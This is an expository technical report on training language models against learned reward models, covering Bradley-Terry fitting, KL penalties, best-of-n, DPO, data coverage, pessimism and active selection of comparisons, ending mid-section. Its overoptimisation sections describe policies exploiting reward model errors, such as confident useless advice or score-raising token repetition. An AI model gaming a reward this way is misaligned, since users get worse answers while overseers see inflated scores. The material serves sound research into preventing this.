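# Covering and exploring human preferences when training against a learned reward

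## How a model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers show people two or more responses to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI researchers were applying the method to language models by 2019, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT later brought it into general use. Developers now combine it with other kinds of training, including training with rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether a sum is correct. Nobody can write such a check for whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible, so training for those qualities still relies on someone's judgement.

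Comparisons suit the purpose because people find them easier than the alternatives. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early trials people struggled to give consistent numerical scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, notes that choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

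People compare only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and responses, so training depends on the reward model's extrapolation for the rest.

### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a gardener types: "The leaves on my tomato plants are turning yellow. What should I do?" For any prompt like this the language model defines a probability distribution over responses, and in that role researchers call it the policy. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy. Developers sample three responses from it:

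- A names overwatering and a lack of nitrogen as likely causes and explains how to tell them apart.
- B tells the gardener to water more.
- C gives correct but general advice about looking after the soil.

A labeller reads all three responses and ranks them A, C, B, which gives three comparisons: A over C, A over B and C over B. Ziegler and colleagues instead asked people to pick the best of four responses, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used pairs. For the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

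The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 2. The gap between A and B is 2, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135, or about 88%. A gap of 1, as between A and C, gives 73%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

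Fitting works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and training adjusts the network to lower the average over the dataset. If the reward model already puts A two points above B and the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the labeller chose B, it is 2.13, and the adjustment is correspondingly larger.

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the rewards of all three tomato answers leaves every predicted probability unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same choices if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another, because no labeller compared them.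 Developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

The Bradley-Terry model also makes assumptions about people. If A beats C with odds of about 2.7 to 1, and C beats B with the same odds, the model implies that A beats B with odds of about 7.4 to 1, even if nobody has compared them. In its basic form, the model also assumes that every labeller has the same reward function. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between labellers can bias the fitted reward.

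### Optimising the policy

With the reward model fitted, developers train the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ρ)

where π is the policy in training, ρ is the reference policy, and the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The score r is now a proxy reward, since it stands in for a judgement that no person has made. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved: it is the average, over the new policy's responses, of log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)). It equals zero when the two distributions match. If the new policy makes each of its responses ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

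The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy in small steps to make responses with a high penalised score more likely. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

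The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of the reward:

π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Imagine that the reference policy can give only A, B and C, each a third of the time. With β at 1 the optimal policy gives A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%. Halving β raises A to 87% and leaves B under 2%. Adding a constant to all three rewards again changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it.

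As the policy changes, its responses come to differ from those that people compared. Developers can accept this and gather all comparisons before training, which is offline collection. Or they can keep collecting comparisons on the changing policy's responses and refit the reward model as they go, which is online collection. Ziegler and colleagues tried both, and refitted their reward model 19 times during an online run. Usage of the terms varies. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline, but they alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything gathered so far, which is online collection in large steps by the definition here. Commercial practice looks similar. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes vendors delivering comparisons in weekly batches and mentions that data collection for Meta's Llama 2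 ran to 14 stages.

### Best-of-n sampling and DPO

A reward model can also improve responses without training the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For the tomato prompt with n = 3, if the samples are A, B and C, the gardener gets A because it has the highest proxy reward.

This procedure also moves the distribution of responses away from the reference policy, and a standard formula gives the distance:

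KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A response's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reference policy's samples that score no higher. The rank of a single sample is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) under the best-of-n density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

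For n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which is only about 10 nats. Distance grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples, which is usually the case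 for long free-form answers but often not for a yes-or-no question. The paper also shows that the selected response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy, as judged by the reward model, at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the exact solution above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two responses. This gives the loss −log σ(β[log(π(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x))]), where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one. Minimising it makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the policy currently ranks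 a pair the wrong way round. In its basic form DPO is an offline method that needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling during training. It makes the same assumptions as the Bradley-Terry model.

### What the comparisons sample

A preference dataset contains a sample of prompts, responses to them, and people who judge those responses. Coverage is the extent to which all three include the cases where we will have to rely on the reward model. The InstructGPT data, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, show why the number of comparisons is a poor guide to coverage.

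The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. Each prompt had four to nine ranked responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. Ranking more responses adds comparisons but no new prompts. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that OpenAI had first seeded with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the finished model offered several theories. The researchers suspected it did so because the training prompts included too few questions with false premises, though they did not test this.

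Most of the responses came from models that had only learned from written examples, and a smaller number came from policies already trained on a reward. The labellers' choices therefore contain little information about kinds of answer that the early models seldom gave. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown. If all three tomato answers had been wrong, one of them would still have gone into the dataset as the preferred response. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released come from a task that limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, a few dozen words. However carefully people made these comparisons, they contain almost no information about what makes a good two-page summary.

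OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and selected them partly for their agreement with its researchers. To save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons. With a single label, there is no way to tell a mistake from a considered view that others would dispute, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To check whether the reward model carried over to new people, OpenAI split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on labellers whose choices had been used in training. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same team, so the test does not measure how well the reward model predicts the preferences of the wider public who use such models.

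Outsiders can rarely make even this kind of assessment. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training comparisons and then predicts poorly on held-out comparisons from the same source. This happened to OpenAI with InstructGPT. When the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the same response appeared in several pairs, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together in training.

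Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons directly reveals overfitting. In practice, reward models reach at best 60 to 75% accuracy on these comparisons, according to *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023). Some of the errors must occur because people disagree with one another, and no reward model could eliminate those errors.

Overoptimisation appears only once something is optimised against the reward model. Suppose the tomato prompt has another possible response, D, a long and confident recommendation of a useless spray, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand samples. The chance that D is among the three responses shown to a labeller is 0.3%, so probably nobody judges it. People would rank D last, but the reward model, extrapolating, gives it a 10. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely falls, because D is almost never in them. Yet with β at 1, the optimal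 policy now gives D 69% of the time. Best-of-n returns D in 0.4% of cases when n is 4 and in 63% when n is 1,000. Raising β to 2 lowers the optimal policy's share of D to 5%, but the policy then gives the good answer A only 48% of the time.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Optimisation makes high-scoring responses more common, whether or not the scores are accurate. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, makes a slightly different distinction between an overfitted model, which fails to generalise, and an overoptimised one, which does improve at its proxy objective, though that objective was not quite the right one. His examples include wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Both descriptions fit the case of D. More held-out comparisons from the reference policy would be very unlikely to expose the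 error, but comparisons on the optimised policy's own responses would expose it at once.

### Kinds of evidence, and the simulated labeller

Detecting overoptimisation requires a second measure, the gold reward, which represents how people would truly judge the model's outputs. Studies differ mainly in the source of this measure.

- Theory assumes a true reward and derives what follows when the learned one departs from it. Whether real reward models meet the assumptions is a separate matter.
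- In simulations another network plays the labeller, so researchers can look up the right answer for any response.
- Experiments with human labellers replace that network with people, at much greater cost and usually on a few tasks.
- Surveys ask larger and more varied groups what they prefer. They bear on whose judgement a dataset represents, and much less on what optimisation does with it.
- Audits feed chosen responses to finished reward models to see what raises the score.
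- Deployed systems show the effects on real users, generally without a controlled comparison.

Much of what researchers know about overoptimisation comes from simulation, mainly because human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks. Measuring quality adds to the cost, because estimating a single preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 independent judgements. A curve of quality against optimisation needs many such estimates for every size of reward model and of dataset.

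Ziegler and colleagues had already used a mock labeller in 2019, a classifier of product reviews that always chose the more positive text. Gao and colleagues used the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters as theirs, and defined its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and fitted smaller proxy reward models to most of those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy, measure both scores throughout, and find the point at which the gold reward started to fall.

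Such a labeller differs from human ones in ways that affect how to interpret the results. It always chose the response with the higher gold score, so its labels had no random errors or inconsistencies, and it belonged to the same family of networks as the proxies trained on its labels. It also inherits any errors in its own training data. OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward humility and the reward model had learned this. If they were right, the simulation counts needlessly hedged answers as good.

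## Theory: why optimisation finds the errors of a reward model

### One rare mistake

Response D, which recommends the useless spray, makes up one in a thousand of the reference policy's samples, so it appears in 1 − 0.999², or 0.2%, of random pairs. If a reward model were perfect on every other response but got all of those pairs wrong, its held-out accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, 0.2 points is one standard error on a test set of about 52,500 comparisons, so few developers would notice the drop.

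To see how D affects the quality of best-of-n, suppose that the gold rewards of ordinary responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that D has a gold reward of −3.

| n | Prompts on which best-of-n returns D | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

Up to about 100 samples, the extra samples mostly find better ordinary responses. By 1,000 samples, D has displaced most of them, and the average result is worse than with a single sample. The gold reward rises and then falls, although the reward model is wrong about only one response in a thousand.

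### Noise on every response

A real reward model is slightly wrong about everything. Write X for the gold reward of a response and Z for the error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. (This Z has nothing to do with the normalising constant Z(x).) If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

for each unit of proxy reward. Let both have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the ratio one half. The best of 100 samples then has a proxy reward 3.55 above average and a gold reward 1.77 above average. For 1,000 samples the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect reward model would have gained 2.51 and 3.24, so the noise costs 29% of the improvement at every n.

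The proxy reward made the improvement look twice as large as it was. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a mild case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It never makes the gold reward fall, because responses with higher scores are still better on average, however high the scores go.

Training with a KL penalty gives the same result. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp((X + Z)/β), which equals exp(X/β) × exp(Z/β). Since Z is independent of X, the factor exp(Z/β) does not change the distribution of X. The policy therefore reaches the same gold reward as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. The noise only increases the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, from Var(X)/(2β²) to (Var(X) + Var(Z))/(2β²) nats.

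Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) state a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the gold reward, both are light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β shrinks. So independent, light-tailed noise can't explain why the gold reward fell in the simulations by Gao and colleagues. Either the errors must be larger on bad responses, as with D, or some errors must be far more extreme than a normal distribution allows.

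### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error exceeding s shrinks more slowly than any exponential as s grows, meaning that exp(ts) × P(error > s) grows without limit for every positive t. Normal distributions are light-tailed and power laws are heavy-tailed.

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the reward model's error exceeds s with probability 1/s³. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such a response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead gives responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 samples also raises the average by at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise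 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution, policies exist with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. They also prove that a light-tailed gold reward can hardly change when the divergence is that small. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward goes to infinity while the gold reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. The trained model is not necessarily worse than the reference policy.

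Selection by threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a developer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a much heavier tail (the formal condition is slightly stricter), nearly all the remaining responses score highly because of a huge error, and their average gold reward returns to that of an unselected response.

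A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of safety when errors are heavy-tailed. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. The policy that training reaches depends on the optimiser's path, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence will both grow. They expect more trouble where developers adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. With the divergence fixed, the easiest way to raise the proxy reward may be to make rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of ordinary outputs fall.

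Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found none worth exploiting. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. The larger model's results on random strings were less clear, and nobody can search all possible responses, but these reward models probably don't have tails heavy enough for the catastrophic result.

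They attribute overoptimisation to errors that depend on quality, which the reassuring theorem rules out by assumption. Such errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. In their example, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but is noisy about middling ones, those with gold rewards between −1 and 1. Past a certain point, almost all the top scores belong to middling responses whose scores were raised by noise, so further selection can't lift the gold reward above 1.

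Clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails. But a score of only 10 was enough for D to dominate the policy, so bounding the reward does not solve the problem of rare responses.

### Training error, regret and coverage

Regret is the gap in average gold reward between a good policy, used as the standard of comparison, and the policy the developer ends up with. Training error is how far the proxy reward is from the gold reward on the responses in the data. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as ε², the average squared difference over the reference policy's responses. Suppose the reference policy gives D with probability 0.001, and D has a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of −3. If every other score is right, ε² is 0.001 × 13², or 0.169, but a policy that always gives D has an average error of 13.

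The link between the two is a coverage coefficient, the average ratio between a response's probability under the policy π and under the reference policy ρ:

C(π) = average over responses from π of π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)

When A, B and C are the only possible answers to the tomato prompt, the optimal policy at β = 1 has a coefficient of about 1.5. If D is also possible, the optimal policy gives it 69% of the time and the coefficient is about 470. A policy that always gives D has a coefficient of 1,000.

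By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × ε²)

For the policy that always gives D, the right-hand side is √(1,000 × 0.169) = 13. The bound holds with equality here, so no better general bound exists.

Now let π̂ be the policy that maximises the proxy reward and π* the good policy. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the proxy, its regret can come only from the reward model undervaluing π* or overvaluing π̂:

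regret ≤ √(C(π*) × ε²) + √(C(π̂) × ε²)

A low training error guarantees low regret only if both coefficients are small. The optimiser chooses π̂ for its high scores, which does not ensure that C(π̂) is small.

The guarantee holds again if the training error is small enough. If the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least p, no coefficient can exceed 1/p, and regret goes to zero as ε does. But p can be extremely small. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and ε² would have to be smaller than that for the bound to be informative.

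A better algorithm can't fully remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing a response, and any coefficient C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a case with regret of at least ¼√(C × ε²). In that case, C is the good policy's coefficient, so the difficulty is that the reference policy seldom gives good responses. With ε at 0.1 and C at 100, the regret is at least 0.25. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real prompts resemble it.

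KL divergence is a poor substitute for the coefficient because it averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a very large ratio can add little to it. The policy that gives D 69% of the time is only 4.2 nats from the reference policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that the largest ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence. A policy can stay within one nat of the reference policy and still give, 10% of the time, a response that the reference policy gives about once in 220,000 samples.

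The amount of coverage also matters. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) separates two conditions. The first is that the training data could in principle include every response the policy gives, in which case unlimited data would identify the right answer. The second is that the ratios stay below some cap, which is needed to control the error that carries over from finite data. Any part of the policy above the cap adds its own term to the bound. D meets the first condition because the reference policy sometimes gives it, but with a cap of 10, 69% of the optimised policy's responses have ratios above the cap.

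### Pessimism

Developers can remove only one of the two sources of regret, overvaluing π̂. They do this by replacing each score with an estimate that is very unlikely to be too high. Regret then depends only on how well the data cover the good policy. This approach, called pessimism, comes from research on reinforcement learning with fixed datasets.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their counterexample has four possible responses, which differ in two features that matter, labelled "long" and "names a cause" here for illustration.

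| Response | Long | Names a cause | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| Q | yes | no | −1.0 |
| R | no | no | 0.0 |
| S | no | yes | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n comparisons, of which one is between Q and R and the rest are between P and Q. The many P-Q comparisons give a precise estimate of the value of naming a cause, but the estimated value of length depends on one person's choice between Q and R. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that person has a 27% chance of preferring Q. If they do, maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward model, gives length a positive weight, and the policy then picks P or Q and loses at least 1 point compared with S. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1, so adding P-Q comparisons doesn't help. The reward model still predicts nearly all the comparisons in its data about as well as any model could.

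The pessimistic method scores each policy using whichever set of weights is worst for it, among all sets reasonably consistent with the data, and picks the policy with the highest score. A single comparison isn't enough to rule out a large negative weight on length, so P and Q get low scores. The score of S depends only on the weight for naming a cause, which can be estimated accurately from the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

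The data cover S, even though nobody compared it with anything, because P and Q differ in exactly the feature that S has. Covering features is therefore less demanding than covering individual responses, provided that the reward model has the right features. The example also depends on the data containing only one Q-R comparison however large n becomes. If Q-R pairs made up a fixed share of the data, maximum likelihood would eventually get the weight right, but it would need more data if the pairs were rarer.

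For a large neural network, developers can't compute the set of consistent weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty serves as an approximation, because it keeps the policy where the data are. Later work is less confident. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a KL-penalised policy can fail to achieve the best guarantee whatever the value of β, and they replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. It charges for the ratio itself, where KL charges for the logarithm. The optimal policy becomes

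π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with the score, where under KL it grows exponentially. In the tomato example with β = 1, the change cuts D's share from 69% to 0.9%, while A gets 66% and C 33%. It doesn't know that D is bad. It just can't raise a rare response very far on the strength of one score.

### Best-of-n as a special case

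Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its coverage coefficient is at most n. The regret bound of Huang and colleagues has, apart from constants, the form

R × C(π*) × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

where R is the range of the reward. The part that shrinks with n is the chance of having missed a good response. The part that grows is the exposure to the reward model's errors. A developer has only n to control both, which accounts for the rise and fall in the first table.

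Even with the ideal n, the regret of best-of-n can be of the order of ε^(2/3), where the best possible method achieves ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues reach the better rate with a procedure that draws n samples and accepts or rejects each according to the chi-squared formula. Because β, rather than n, limits exposure to errors, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. The right β depends on ε and C(π*), which nobody knows in practice, so developers must still tune it.

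The researchers tested the pessimistic procedure on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where checking the answer gives the gold reward directly. With 8,192 samples per question, a small language model and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to a single sample. The pessimistic procedure raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, the two did about equally well, with gains of 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for the pessimistic procedure. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic procedure, because the researchers used the best β for each task but left n fixed. Many of the other differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers suspect that questions with a right answer are an easy case for best-of-n, because a good policy there spreads its probability evenly over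 the correct answers, and the theory predicts that best-of-n then does nearly as well as possible.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty are designed to reach the same optimal policy, but Song and colleagues show that they can produce different policies when the data cover only some responses. They call training online when the policy generates responses during training and the KL penalty is computed on those responses. The reward model is still fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, so in this report's terms the collection is offline.

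Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy gives only the first two. The third never appears in DPO's training data, so the data provide no evidence of whether it is good. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so a policy can scale both down by the same factor without changing the loss, and the missing probability goes to the third. In the DPO formula, multiplying both probabilities by exp(−0.1/β) produces an error of only 0.1 in the implied reward of each. The third response then gets 9.5% of the probability when β is 1 and 63% when β is 0.1.

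In this example the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective that DPO was meant to maximise. Language models give every string positive probability, so in practice the divergence is finite but may be very large.

A policy that trains on its own samples is penalised for the third response as soon as it gives it. If the proxy reward lies between −R and R, no policy can gain more than 2R over the reference policy. The optimal policy's penalty cannot exceed its gain, so its divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. Online training therefore needs good coverage only of policies within that divergence. Song and colleagues prove that for DPO, good coverage of every policy is both necessary and sufficient.

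How much this protects depends on R and β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, about twice the distance of best-of-60,000, and ratios can still be very large within it. The proof also needs the proxy reward to be bounded, because online training would fail as well if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. It needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 nats to 49, and GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 50.5% of the time, up from 44%. The penalty targets the mechanism described in the theory, but the improvement may have other causes, and the results remained below those published for PPO.

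### Assumptions that real models break

Zhu and colleagues' guarantees require the reward to be linear in fixed, known features. Developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the weights. Zhu and colleagues' extension to nonlinear rewards has an error term that doesn't vanish however many comparisons people make, and they left removing it as an open problem. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies networks that must learn the features, for rewards that depend on a single direction in the input. It evaluates the fitted reward by the gold reward of the resulting policy, and finds that this gold reward depends on the shape of the reward function near its maximum. This setup is closer to practice, although a single direction drastically simplifies what people like about an answer.

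Even for linear rewards, the bounds are too loose to give useful numerical guarantees. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. With the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, the square root of features over comparisons is 0.25. The bound multiplies this by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, because people almost always choose the better of two very unequal responses, so little can be learned from their choices about the size of the gap. For rewards between −5 and 5, the factor is about 150. Even if the unspecified constant and the coverage term are both 1, the bound on the loss is about 38, although the largest possible loss is 10.

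Most of this theory also relies on the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about people. It usually analyses the exact optimum of the objective, which PPO may never reach. For example, a policy that never samples D can't learn to give it. Stopping training early can therefore avoid problems that would occur at the optimum, and the theorems don't account for this.

Another response to poor coverage is to correct the reward model as the policy moves. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves error bounds for reward models fitted with importance weights, which give a comparison more weight if the current policy is more likely to produce its responses. These weights are again ratios of probabilities, and when they reach the hundreds, as they do for D, a few comparisons dominate the fit and any mistakes in them have a large effect on the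 reward model. If no comparison includes D, reweighting cannot help, and someone has to ask a labeller about it.

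## Theory: choosing which comparisons to ask for

### What passive exploration misses

Suppose the tomato prompt has another response, E, which asks whether the yellowing began on the old leaves or the new ones and explains what each would mean. People would rate it one point above every other answer, but the reference policy gives it only once in 1,000 samples. Under passive exploration, labellers compare whatever the policy samples, so E appears in about one random pair in 500. After 500 comparisons on this prompt, there is still a 37% chance that nobody has judged E.

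Missing E makes the learned policy much worse. If all the other answers were equally good and β were 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of E by exp(10), about 22,000, and answer with E 96% of the time.

Collecting comparisons online mainly corrects reward model scores that are too high. If a response's score is too high, the policy gives that response more often, labellers see it, and its score falls. If the score is too low, training makes the response rarer, so labellers are less likely to see the comparison that would reveal the mistake.

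Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO, which retrains the policy on a growing set of comparisons between its own samples, can still perform poorly after many comparisons. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a case with two responses and a reference policy that seldom gives the better one. With some fixed probability, every policy trained on up to ½ × exp(1/(8β)) comparisons falls at least 1/8 short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective. That limit is about 260 comparisons when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when β is 0.01, the two values that Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite for InstructGPT. Xie and colleagues chose the reference policy to make the problem hard, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur.

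Active exploration means choosing comparisons for what the answers would teach. That requires a rule for predicting which answers will be useful.

### Information gain

Suppose a developer has three reward models that fit the existing comparisons equally well. For a new pair of responses, each model predicts the probability that people will choose the one on the left.

If three models each predict a 0.5 probability that the labeller will pick the left-hand response, the variance of their predictions is 0. The labeller's choice is unpredictable, but neither choice would change the models' weights. If the predictions are instead 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is about 0.107. If the labeller then picks the left-hand response, the weights go from a third each to 7%, 33% and 60%.

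Information gain measures this in bits:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the total unpredictability of the answer, which is 1 bit for both pairs. The second is the unpredictability that would remain if we knew which model was right, which comes from noise in people's choices. It is 1 bit for the close call and 0.65 bits for the disputed pair, so the gains are 0 and 0.35 bits. The difference between the terms is the epistemic uncertainty that the answer can be expected to remove.

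The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information gain in 1956. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) applied the formula above to preferences in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Choosing questions carefully matters in robotics because a person might have to watch two motions to answer each one. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose pairs of simulated car trajectories for people to compare, so that each answer would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that two identical trajectories score perfectly on this criterion, because either answer appears to rule out half of the possibilities. They used information gain instead, which is zero for identical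 trajectories and favours questions people can answer with confidence.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the variance among several reward models as a substitute for information gain that is easier to compute, and found that it made results worse on some tasks. One weakness of any such rule is that the models may share a mistake. If all three undervalue E by the same amount, they don't disagree about it. Another is that all knowledge of the reward counts equally toward information gain, including knowledge of which of two terrible answers is worse.

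### Optimal experimental design

Optimal design assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let v be the difference between two responses' features, and p the probability that people choose the first. Each label adds p(1 − p) × v vᵀ to an information matrix M, and the variance of the estimated reward gap between the two responses is approximately vᵀM⁻¹v. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the largest such variance among the candidate comparisons.

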